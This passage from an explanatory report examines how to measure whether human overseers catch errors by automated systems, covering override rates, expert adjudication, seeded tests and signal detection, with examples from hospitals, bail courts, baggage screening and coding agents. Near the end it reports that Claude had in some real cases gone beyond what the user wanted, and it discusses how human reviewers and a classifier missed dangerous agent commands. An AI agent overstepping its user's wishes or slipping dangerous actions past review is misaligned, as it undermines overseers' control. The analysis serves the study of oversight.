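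High agreement is also less surprising when prison staff have supplied the ratings the software uses to calculate risk. If they rate a prisoner's risk factors as serious, their colleagues may well agree with the high result. Drawing on legal sources, technical evaluations and institutional documents, Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and institutional pressure have led Spanish officials to set aside their own judgement when they use such tools. The argument may be right about the pressure, but an agreement rate of 95% can't show whether the validators gave in to it.

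### Disengagements in California

California required companies that tested automated cars on public roads to report their number of disengagements, a kind of override count, each year. Its regulations defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed, or because the safety driver needed to take over immediately for the car to operate safely. People outside the companies then divided each company's test miles by its number of disengagements and publicly ranked the companies by the result.

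This calculation uses miles instead of outputs because a moving car doesn't make separate, countable recommendations. But there are far fewer chances to go wrong in a mile on an empty motorway than in a mile in central San Francisco. A company that tests an unfinished feature on difficult streets will have more disengagements than one that repeats an easy route, even if its cars are better.

The definition also left room for judgement. Suppose a car hesitates behind a delivery van and the driver takes the wheel. Two companies could report this differently while both believing that they had followed the rule. One might count it as a disengagement, while the other might decide afterwards that the car would have managed safely on its own and leave it out.

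Small counts make the ranking even less reliable. A company with six disengagements in 60,000 miles scores 10,000 miles per disengagement. Even if disengagements occur independently and at a constant underlying rate, six events are compatible with a true figure between about 4,600 and 27,000 miles. Two companies could easily swap places from one year to the next by chance.

A public ranking also gives companies an incentive to improve their scores without improving their cars. They can choose easier roads, read the definition of a disengagement narrowly or encourage drivers to wait longer before they intervene. Encouraging drivers to wait is dangerous because safety drivers are there to take over when in doubt. The count leaves out cases where a driver should have taken over and didn't, so less careful supervision can improve the score. In 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed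 replacing the disengagement reports with reports on particular kinds of system failure.

### Where the rate is useful

The override rate is more informative when most of what affects it stays the same. Suppose the hospital wants to compare two versions of its dosing adviser. It could assign patients to them at random and show the recommendations to the same doctors on identical screens. If doctors override 10% of the old version's recommendations and 7% of the new one's, the new version is probably better, provided that doctors are more likely to override wrong recommendations than sound ones. The comparison doesn't show how much better it is. A fall of three points in the override rate could mean that errors fell by about four points if the doctors are attentive, or by about 20 if they are as careless as those in the earlier table.

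Sudden changes in the override rate are worth investigating because they are more likely to come from a software change, which can be dated, than from a change in attention, which is usually gradual. If overrides of warfarin recommendations jump from 10% to 30% on the day of an update, the update is the likely cause. A sudden drop is also worth investigating, since a redesigned screen that makes "accept" the default button could lower the rate without any improvement in the advice.

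The hospital has to allow for chance before it reacts. With 1,000 recommendations a week and a true override rate of 10%, the weekly figure will usually fall between about 8% and 12%. A doctor who sees only 50 recommendations would override five on average, but anything from one to nine is unremarkable. Real logs vary more because their entries aren't independent. The allergy alerts in Birmingham averaged 11 per patient, so one patient with a long allergy list could noticeably change a doctor's rate.

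Some differences in override rates are too large for chance to explain. In Riyadh, doctors heeded one alert 98% of the time but almost always dismissed others. The reason for such a difference is worth investigating. The alert may be unusually useful, in which case the hospital could learn from it, or doctors may have had a practical reason to comply that had nothing to do with its quality.

Unusually high or low override rates can be informative too, especially if the hospital has a rough idea of the adviser's error rate. Suppose that rate is 8%, and over several thousand recommendations one doctor overrides 2% while a colleague overrides 25%. The first doctor can have caught at most a quarter of the errors. The colleague must have rejected at least 18% of the sound recommendations, even if they caught every error. These limits hold only if the adviser is equally reliable for both doctors'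 patients. If the colleague treats people with kidney failure, for whom the adviser's doses are often too high, most of those overrides may be correct. The hospital would have to read a sample of both doctors' cases to find out.

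## Checking who was right, the system or the overseer

In *adjudication*, independent experts review logged decisions and judge whether the system or the overseer was right. This is slow and expensive, but unlike the override rate, it can provide an estimate of how many of the system's outputs were wrong and how many of those the overseers caught.

### How a review works

The reviewers write down what will count as a wrong recommendation before they open any patient's chart. For the dosing adviser, they might call a warfarin dose wrong if it differs from the hospital guideline's dose by more than a fifth. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, teams wrote separate criteria for each type of alert, using guidelines and their own clinical experience, and revised the criteria until team members agreed.

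Whether an override is judged appropriate can depend on the criteria used. Wong, Rehr and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Harm Associated with High Dose-Range Clinical Decision Support Overrides*, reviewed alerts about high doses in intensive care. They judged 426 of the 429 overrides for continuous infusions appropriate because the doses followed the hospital's own guidelines. The same doses exceeded the limits in the commercial drug database used for the alerts.

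Next, the reviewers draw a sample that includes acceptances as well as overrides, and someone removes anything from the files that could sway them, such as laboratory results that arrived after the decision. Ideally the reviewers also don't know what the doctor did or how the patient fared. One way to do this is to show them only the patient's data and the recommended dose, and ask whether that dose was right. For overrides, they then judge the dose the doctor entered instead, since a doctor can replace one bad dose with another bad dose.

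Many reviews fall short of this. In 2025 Zeltzer and colleagues compared an AI's recommendations with physicians' final decisions in a virtual urgent-care clinic. According to a summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reviewers rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of cases and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. But HCPLive (2025) reported that the reviewers knew which recommendations were the AI's, so their opinions of AI could have raised or lowered its scores. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* adds that nearly 60% of disagreements needed a third expert to settle them. The physicians may not have seen the AI's recommendations, in which case a different decision wasn't an override.

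At least two reviewers should judge each case independently. Researchers usually report their agreement as *kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each call 90% of overrides right. If they picked those cases independently and at random, they would still agree on 82% of cases (90% × 90% plus 10% × 10%). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

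Among the studies Poly and colleagues reviewed, those that reported kappa gave values from 0.79 to 0.97, described in the review as excellent. Wong and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.87 and raw agreement of 88%, but their reviewers judged about 89% of the overrides appropriate. If the reviewers were choosing only between appropriate and inappropriate, 88% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.4. The published value makes more sense if they were choosing among many categories, such as which criterion applied to each case. Even a genuine kappa of 0.97 shows only that the reviewers were consistent, since two pharmacists who apply the same mistaken rule will also agree perfectly.

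### Why the acceptances matter

Reviewing only the overrides doesn't show how many of the system's errors the overseer missed, because those errors are among the acceptances. Reviewers may still choose the overrides because there are often fewer of them and they look like the interesting cases. Suppose the hospital reviews only the dosing adviser's 100 overrides and finds that doctors were right in 60. It could get the same result whether doctors had missed 20 wrong doses or 240 among the 900 acceptances.

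So the hospital also draws 180 of the acceptances at random, and the reviewers find that 48 of those recommendations were wrong. Each sampled acceptance represents five in the log, so doctors accepted about 240 wrong doses in total.

| | In the log | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong in the whole log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 100 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Accepted | 900 | 180 | 48 | 240 |
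| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 108 | 300 |

The three rates follow directly:

- *e* = 300 / 1,000 = 30%
- *s* = 60 / 300 = 20%
- *f* = 40 / 700 = 5.7%

This is the hospital with the poor adviser and the careless doctors. The scaling step is essential because the sample contains every override but only a fifth of the acceptances. Pooling the 280 reviewed cases without scaling would give an error rate of 39% and a catch rate of 56%.

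The sample had 48 errors in 180 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 180 to 300 for the number of missed errors. The catch rate is therefore between about 17% and 25%, and the error rate between 24% and 36%. The hospital would probably switch the adviser off at either end of those ranges, so a larger sample isn't worth the reviewers' time.

A good adviser is harder to assess. If doctors had missed only 20 errors, a sample of 180 acceptances would contain about four. Finding four would be consistent with roughly 5 to 50 missed errors in the whole log, so the catch rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 92%. To narrow that range, the hospital could review more acceptances. It could also sample more heavily from groups where it expects errors, such as patients with kidney failure, as long as it weights each group by its share of the log. Another option is to run seeded tests,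 planting known errors and counting how many the doctors catch.

Studies of hospital alerts have often reviewed overrides alone. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices. Clinicians had accepted 40% of them. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and judged 68.2% appropriate. Because the review covered only overrides by the heaviest overriders, it can't show whether those clinicians were worse than their colleagues, or how many of the roughly 10,000 accepted alerts led a doctor to change a sound prescription.

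### What reviewers of hospital alerts found

Across the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, the share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The lowest figure comes from a study of kidney alerts and the highest from outpatients with a recorded allergy. The table gives the range for each type of alert.

| Type of alert | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
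|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 83% to 100% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 84% |
| Drugs for older patients | 14.3% to 57% |
| Kidney function | 12% to 87.5% |

These ranges come from the individual results the review lists. Its abstract gives wider ranges for allergy (from 63.4%) and interactions (up to 95%), but those two values seem to be misplaced override rates.

Overrides of allergy alerts were usually right, but overrides of interaction alerts were much less reliably so. One likely reason is that a single fact can refute an allergy alert, such as the patient having taken the drug last month without trouble. An interaction alert more often describes a risk that persists, so overriding it is sound only if somebody monitors the patient. The highest and lowest figures for interaction alerts need some caution. The 0% comes from the 15 intensive-care overrides that clinicians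 had labelled "Inaccurate warning", which are hardly typical. Two studies of outpatient practices over the same three years, with several researchers in common, found that 12% and 68.2% of interaction overrides were right. The size of that gap suggests that the choice of cases and criteria affects the result at least as much as the doctors' skill does.

Medication records help reviewers judge an override more than the doctor's stated reason does. At the Birmingham hospital that Masud and colleagues studied, doctors chose "Allergy information not correct" for only 0.4% of overrides, although in most cases the patient had already received the drug. The records aren't conclusive, because a patient can receive a drug and react badly to it. Poly and colleagues mention a clinician who overrode an alert about the antibiotic vancomycin on the grounds that the patient had tolerated it before, but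 the patient developed a rash.

Sometimes the alert and the override are both sound. The trade publication EHRIntelligence reported on a study of kidney alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians had overridden every alert in the study. Where the alert advised a dose change, reviewers judged 12.5% of the alerts and 90.5% of the overrides appropriate. These figures add up to 103%, so the reviewers must have approved of both in at least 3% of cases. A doctor might accept that a patient's kidneys are weak and still want the full dose for a dangerous infection. Reviewers therefore need to record separate judgements of the system's output and the overseer's response.

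Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, checked both overrides and acceptances in the emergency department of Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. Alerts there appear as a line of text that doctors can ignore without clicking. From 20 frequently overridden alerts, the researchers drew 200 cases that the log counted as overridden and 182 that it didn't. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged only 28 of the 382 alerts (7.3%) relevant to the patient, but 353 of the doctors' responses (92.4%) appropriate.

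Their counts are detailed enough to estimate all three rates. Of the 382 alerts, 354 were irrelevant, so *e* is 93%. Doctors rightly overrode 340 of those, which makes *s* about 96%. They wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, which makes *f* 54%. If they had been dismissing everything blindly, *f* would have been as high as *s*. With only 28 relevant alerts, the true value of *f* could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three quarters. The sample also covers only alerts that doctors often override, and the reviewers agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.47 on the alerts and 0.28 on the responses. Kappa is low partly because nearly all cases fall in one category, but the poor agreement still makes the count of 15 wrong overrides less certain.

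The review also showed that doctors had overridden many of the alerts logged as accepted. They had often cancelled an order after an alert and then placed it again. Park and colleagues counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, which brought the total number of overrides to 355. At least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances must therefore have been overrides. The team's earlier study of the same department used only the log and reported an override rate of 61.9%. With the new definition, and a sample chosen from often-overridden alerts, the rate was 92.9%.

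### Whether wrong overrides harm patients

An override can be wrong by the reviewers' criteria and still do no harm, so the study of high-dose alerts by Wong and colleagues followed patients to see whether they were harmed. It covered six adult intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital from September 2016 to April 2017. Prescribers received 1,525 of the alerts and overrode 93%. A pharmacist and a research assistant judged 1,418 overrides, from 755 patients, and found 1,259 (88.8%) appropriate and 159 inappropriate. Two reviewers who didn't know these verdicts then looked for injuries from a drug, called *adverse drug events*, that matched the alert.

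The researchers reported 1.3 events per 100 appropriate overrides and 5.0 per 100 inappropriate ones, and concluded that inappropriate overrides carried a fourfold risk. The second figure comes from one patient. Only 20 of the 159 inappropriate orders led to the patient receiving the drug, and one of those 20 patients, whose kidneys were failing, became confused after too high a dose of the antibiotic cefepime. There were ten events among the 791 appropriate orders that led to a patient receiving the drug. If both groups had carried the same risk, there would still have been at least one event among the 20 about a quarter of the time. When all overrides are counted, including those where the drug wasn't given, the rates are 0.8 per 100 appropriate overrides and 0.6 per 100 inappropriate ones, so the higher rate for inappropriate overrides disappears.

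The other 139 inappropriate orders may be the more important finding. The researchers suggest that pharmacists, nurses or the prescribers themselves noticed many of the mistakes before anyone gave the drug. If so, the hospital was relying on later checks to catch wrong overrides. The reviewers considered all ten events after appropriate overrides unpreventable, so a patient can come to harm even when the doctor was right to override the alert.

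A broader study by the same group, also in intensive care and summarised by Poly and colleagues, provides stronger evidence. It covered five types of alert and counted both definite and potential adverse events. There were 16.5 such events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones, and the rate was higher after inappropriate overrides for every type of alert. The gap was widest for kidney alerts (30.8 against 0) and narrowest for dose alerts (17.6 against 11.1). After statistical adjustment, the odds of an adverse event were about six times as high when the override was inappropriate. Patients with inappropriate overrides also spent 2.25 days longer in intensive care, but the longer stays may have led to the overrides, since patients who stay longer receive more drugs and set off more alerts.

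Some alarming alerts turn out to be harmless to override. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no adverse events after 43 overrides of alerts about drug combinations that the software classed as contraindicated, though 43 cases are too few to rule out a risk of several per cent.

### When outcomes are the judge

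Judging by outcomes would be simpler than using reviewers, but a log contains only the outcome of the option somebody chose. The doctor who lowered the adviser's warfarin dose looks right because the patient's clotting test was in range a week later, but nobody can know whether the patient would have done equally well on the recommended dose.

This problem can be serious in bail decisions. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and an algorithm predicts whether the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. The court learns the outcome if the judge releases someone against the algorithm's advice. But if the judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, that defendant can't miss court or reoffend, so the outcome can never show that the override was a mistake.

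Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released and released 54% of those it would have detained.

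The method depends on the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. All the judges therefore saw similar defendants, but some released just over 70% of them and others more than 95%. The researchers could use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how many of the people a strict judge detains would have missed court or been rearrested if released. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of released defendants who did either, then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the share for all defendants, including those in jail. They repeated this for groups with progressively higher risk scores to work out what would have happened if the algorithm had made the decisions.

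They then compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of defendants, starting with those who had the lowest scores. The shares had to match because a judge who detains more people will usually see less misconduct, even without being better at predicting it.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than they would have by choosing the same number of people to release at random. On average, judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The judges who beat the algorithm overrode it about as often as the others, so override rates would not have identified them.

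This result depends heavily on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed that all detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have caused trouble, which would have put the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. The researchers also assumed that they could extend a trend line, but a version of the analysis that relies less on this assumption still puts the share at 87% or more. Judges might also have done worse because they were pursuing goals other than preventing misconduct. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

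By contrast, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael and Greiner, 2024) reported from a randomised trial that giving judges a risk score did not make their cash bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judges with the score would have made decisions worse. The tools and courts may differ between the studies, and so do the measures. Angelova and colleagues compared how well judges and algorithms rank defendants at a given release rate, whereas the trial scored whole decisions as right or wrong. An algorithm that ranks people well but recommends cash bail too readily could outperform judges on the first measure and still do worse on the second. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that much is still unknown about how judges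 respond to them.

### When overseers do catch errors

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which to investigate, did better in an accidental test. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault then fed wrong data into some of the scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores and checked whether the staff had noticed the errors.

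Staff could, to a considerable extent, tell wrong scores from correct ones. They investigated 66% of all the cases with a mandatory flag, but only 57% of those where the flag was a mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong flags and less than 34% of the correct ones, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. After investigation, the agency offered services to more than half of the families whose true score was higher and 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had picked out families who needed help. Here too, outcomes are missing for the families the agency screened out, because it didn't investigate them.

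De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that staff had heard the call, which the tool had not used, and could look up the original records, where the information was still correct. They think it also helped that staff had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might not do as well.

The bail judges had less information. They generally decided from a short report before a hearing of under five minutes, without having spoken to the defendant. The report included some facts that the algorithm ignored, and Angelova and colleagues found signs that the best judges used them well. In a survey, those judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a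 case in which someone else had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

Together, the two studies suggest that overseers improve accuracy when they have relevant information that the system lacks, or can see that its data are wrong. They are much less likely to improve it by weighing the same facts differently. In the dosing adviser's log, a doctor who lowers a dose because of an antibiotic that isn't yet in the chart deserves more initial trust than one who just thinks the dose looks high. The hospital could review these two kinds of override separately and check whether the difference holds for its own doctors.

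The studies disagree about how much freedom overseers should have. De-Arteaga and colleagues recommend leaving people free to override the system, because faults like Allegheny's are always possible. Angelova and colleagues calculate that automating release decisions would substantially reduce misconduct in the city they studied, although the best judges can still improve on the algorithm. Part of the reason for the disagreement is that the studies defined being right differently. Call staff counted as right when they agreed with the corrected score, and nobody tested whether they could do better than it. Judges had to predict people's behavior better than a working algorithm. Those judges might still have noticed a fault that set every defendant's prior arrests to zero, and the call staff might have been less accurate than the repaired tool.

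## Testing whether the overseer is paying attention

Reviewers can estimate how many errors an overseer missed only if there are enough errors. The imaginary hospital's dosing adviser is wrong 80 times in 1,000, but dangerous actions by an AI agent may be far rarer. Suppose a developer answers 50 permission requests a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. The developer will see about twelve dangerous commands in a working year. Even if reviewers found all twelve and confirmed that the developer blocked six, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 21% to 79%.

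A *seeded test* avoids this shortage. A tester places a known error in the overseer's normal stream of work and records whether the overseer catches it. The tester already knows the right answer, so no panel has to judge the case. If a doctor catches 15 of 20 seeded errors, the hospital can estimate that the doctor's catch rate is between about 51% and 91%. With 75 catches out of 100, the range narrows to between about 65% and 83%.

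### Fictitious weapons in airport baggage

Many airports test their baggage screeners in this way. In *threat image projection*, software inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It records whether the screener spots the weapon and gives feedback, which screeners rarely get otherwise because real bombs are so rare. The share of these images that a screener detects is the catch rate, *s*, which airports call the hit rate. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must take remedial training and pass an image test before they return to work.

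The test depends on how realistic the fake images are. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 of these images and found 34% unrealistic. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed a scene that no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Images were unrealistic much more often when the weapon was projected onto loose items in a tray (65%) than when it was projected into a bag (8%).

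Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the fictitious weapons, but they would probably detect fewer real ones, because most of the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. They might also learn to look for signs of a test instead of a weapon. The scores are still useful for comparing people, since screeners who do better on the projected images also do better on a separate certification test.

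The same problem would arise with the dosing adviser. A recommendation of 500 mg of warfarin would be easy to catch, so it would be a poor test of how the doctor handles a dose that is 30% too high. The hospital could make its tests more realistic by reusing real errors by the adviser that reviewers confirmed during adjudication.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

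The effect also seems to occur among experts at work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, into the routine screening work of 14 radiologists at a large academic hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic.

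Another difference between the two settings, besides the number of cancers, was that the radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that this can't easily explain the result, because people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved. The 30% is not an estimate of how many cancers the clinic normally misses, because the researchers chose cases of varying difficulty, including some cancers that radiologists had overlooked the first time.

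The prevalence effect limits how often an organisation can test people. If the hospital seeded an error into every fifth recommendation, errors would no longer be rare, and doctors would probably catch a larger share of them than they do in ordinary work. Seeding errors less often gives a more accurate result but takes longer to produce enough cases.

### Ability and willingness

A low catch rate may mean that the overseer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, or that the overseer can but intervenes only when very suspicious. *Signal detection theory* separates these two causes. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

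The theory assumes that every output arouses some level of suspicion in the overseer. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the levels for right and wrong outputs form two overlapping bell curves. The overseer overrides when suspicion passes a threshold. *Sensitivity*, written *d′* and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The *criterion*, *c*, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between them. A positive *c* means that the overseer is reluctant to override, and a negative one that they override readily. Both follow from the catch rate and the false-override rate:

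*d′* = z(*s*) − z(*f*)

*c* = −½ × [z(*s*) + z(*f*)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. It is 0 for 50%, 0.84 for 80% and −1.28 for 10%.

Suppose a doctor catches 80% of the dosing adviser's errors and overrides 10% of its sound recommendations. Then *d′* is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12, and *c* is −½ × (0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. A year later, seeded tests show that the doctor catches only 40% of errors. The table gives three explanations, which differ in how often the doctor now overrides sound recommendations.

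| | Catch rate (*s*) | False-override rate (*f*) | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year ago | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Now less willing to intervene | 40% | 1% | 2.07 | 1.29 |
| Now less able to tell right from wrong | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 |
| Now reads only half and accepts the rest | 40% | 5% | 1.39 | 0.95 |

If the doctor is less willing to intervene, the hospital should find out what discourages overrides. It may be a new rule requiring a written justification for each one, like the rule Polish job centres had. If the doctor is less able to tell right from wrong recommendations, the adviser's errors may have become subtler, or a new screen may hide the information that used to reveal them. Inattention can make a doctor seem both less able and less willing, as when the doctor reads half the recommendations as carefully as before and accepts the others unread.

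Being less willing to intervene can also be sensible. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, the doctor would have caught 8 errors and rejected 99 sound doses a year ago. With the stricter threshold, the doctor would catch 4 errors and reject about 10 sound doses. The earlier threshold therefore leads to about 22 more unnecessary overrides for each extra error caught, which is worthwhile if the errors could kill someone but not if they are trivial.

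Seeded errors provide only the catch rate, but an ordinary override log can often provide an estimate of *f*, the rate at which overseers override correct outputs. When errors are rare, nearly all outputs are correct, so the normal override rate is close to *f* unless overseers hardly ever override anything.

The emergency doctors in Seoul, who overrode 96% of irrelevant alerts and 54% of relevant ones, had a *d′* of about 1.7 and a *c* of about −0.9. If the reviewers' verdicts were right, those doctors could tell the alerts apart fairly well but were strongly inclined to dismiss them. The radiologists whom Evans and colleagues tested had a *d′* of about 1.4 and a *c* of 0.16 in the clinic, compared with about 1.8 and −0.28 in the laboratory. With only 50 cancers, the difference in *d′* could easily be due to chance. The change in *c* is better supported, and it suggests that radiologists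 were less willing to report a suspicious image when cancer was rare.

If people are reluctant to intervene because problems are rare, frequent seeded tests might make them more willing. Chen and Howe tried this with volunteers who searched noisy images for a rotated letter T, which appeared in 4% of them. They added images that always contained a T and gave feedback on those, raising the proportion of images with a T to 44%. They compared this with a system used in Australian breast screening, where two people read every image. The extra images made volunteers more willing to report a target, but there was only weak evidence that they got better at recognising one. In a second experiment, with fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, correct reports and false alarms both increased, and volunteers' ability to tell targets from non-targets stayed about the same. Chen and Howe had hoped to take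 the method to a clinical trial but concluded that they couldn't recommend one.

### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic ran a seeded test of how well people oversee its coding agent, Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent in an environment built for the test. The testers knew they were being evaluated in a coding study but didn't know what was being evaluated. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

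Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The automated classifier that Anthropic was about to make the default blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic also reported how often only one of the two blocked a command, so the remaining combinations can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
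| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers had checked the commands the classifier allowed, they would have stopped six more, and 110 would still have run. They blocked 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands may have been harder for anyone to recognise as dangerous.

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

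This result makes the 97% approval rate in Claude Code easier to interpret. Attentive people might approve that many requests if nearly all the commands were safe, but they would not approve 86% of clearly dangerous ones. Nobody knows how many of the rejected plans were bad, so the 39% rejection rate for plans isn't a catch rate. Anthropic could measure the catch rate by inserting flawed plans in the same way.

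Although the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points with 1,053 testers, there are good reasons not to apply the figure directly to working developers. The testers were working on a codebase that wasn't theirs, where a deleted database wouldn't hurt them, so a developer with something to lose might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual.

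Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results could mean that one tester in seven reads every request, or that every tester reads about one request in seven. A company could address the first problem by choosing better overseers, but it would have to change the job to address the second. The decline over a session also comes from comparing different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have been quick clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the test at random.

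Anthropic published no false-override rate for the testers either, so their *d′* and *c* are unknown. If the testers rejected safe commands as often as Claude Code's users reject all commands, about 3% of the time, *d′* would be 0.8 and *c* 1.5. They would then be poor at recognising danger and very reluctant to intervene. The decline is just as hard to interpret. If testers rejected 3% of safe commands throughout, *d′* fell from 0.9 to 0.2, and they almost stopped distinguishing safe commands from dangerous ones. If their rejections of safe commands fell from 10% to 2%, *d′* hardly changed and they only became less willing to reject commands.

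Anthropic was also testing its own product, in an announcement that argued for using it. The classifier may have had an advantage because it was built to block "clearly dangerous" commands. In an earlier evaluation by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The company wrote then that switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully. Even so, a modest advantage of this kind can't explain the gap between 13.6% and 89%. The study is strong evidence that people who approve dozens of commands miss most of the dangerous ones, but weaker evidence of how many a particular developer would miss.

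### Overseers who check and still miss

A missed error doesn't prove that the overseer wasn't trying. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short programming tasks each with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

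Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a result, or 39%. They had made some further check in 65 of the 71 cases, so they rarely just clicked "accept". In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the balance wasn't zero.

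The researchers traced where the checking went wrong and found that in 23 cases, participants made only general checks, such as asking the agent to look over its own work. In five cases they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In another five they produced output that revealed the defect but didn't recognise the defect, and in four they recognised it but failed to fix it. Few of these failures look like inattention, and a reminder to concentrate would probably not have helped much. Programming skill seemed to help, as beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

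Participants missed 43 silent defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organisation that asked its overseers whether they were checking properly would have received reassuring answers. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were a little more informative. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and ten of them said they had been more thorough on the one they caught.

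A visible failure may briefly make people more alert. When a silent defect came directly after a task whose checks had failed, participants resolved 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they resolved 1 of 11. The second group contained only six people, and some defects were much harder than others, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive. The overall figure of 39% may also be higher than it would be in everyday work, because four of the six tasks contained an error of some kind.

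The result also depended on the choice of defect. Participants resolved 75% of the defects in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. A company could therefore make its overseers look good or bad by choosing which defects to seed. To compare two teams, or the same team in different months, it needs defects of similar difficulty.

Physicians in a November 2026 experiment had trouble noticing that an AI had stopped working. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises the study, which appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI that helped classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

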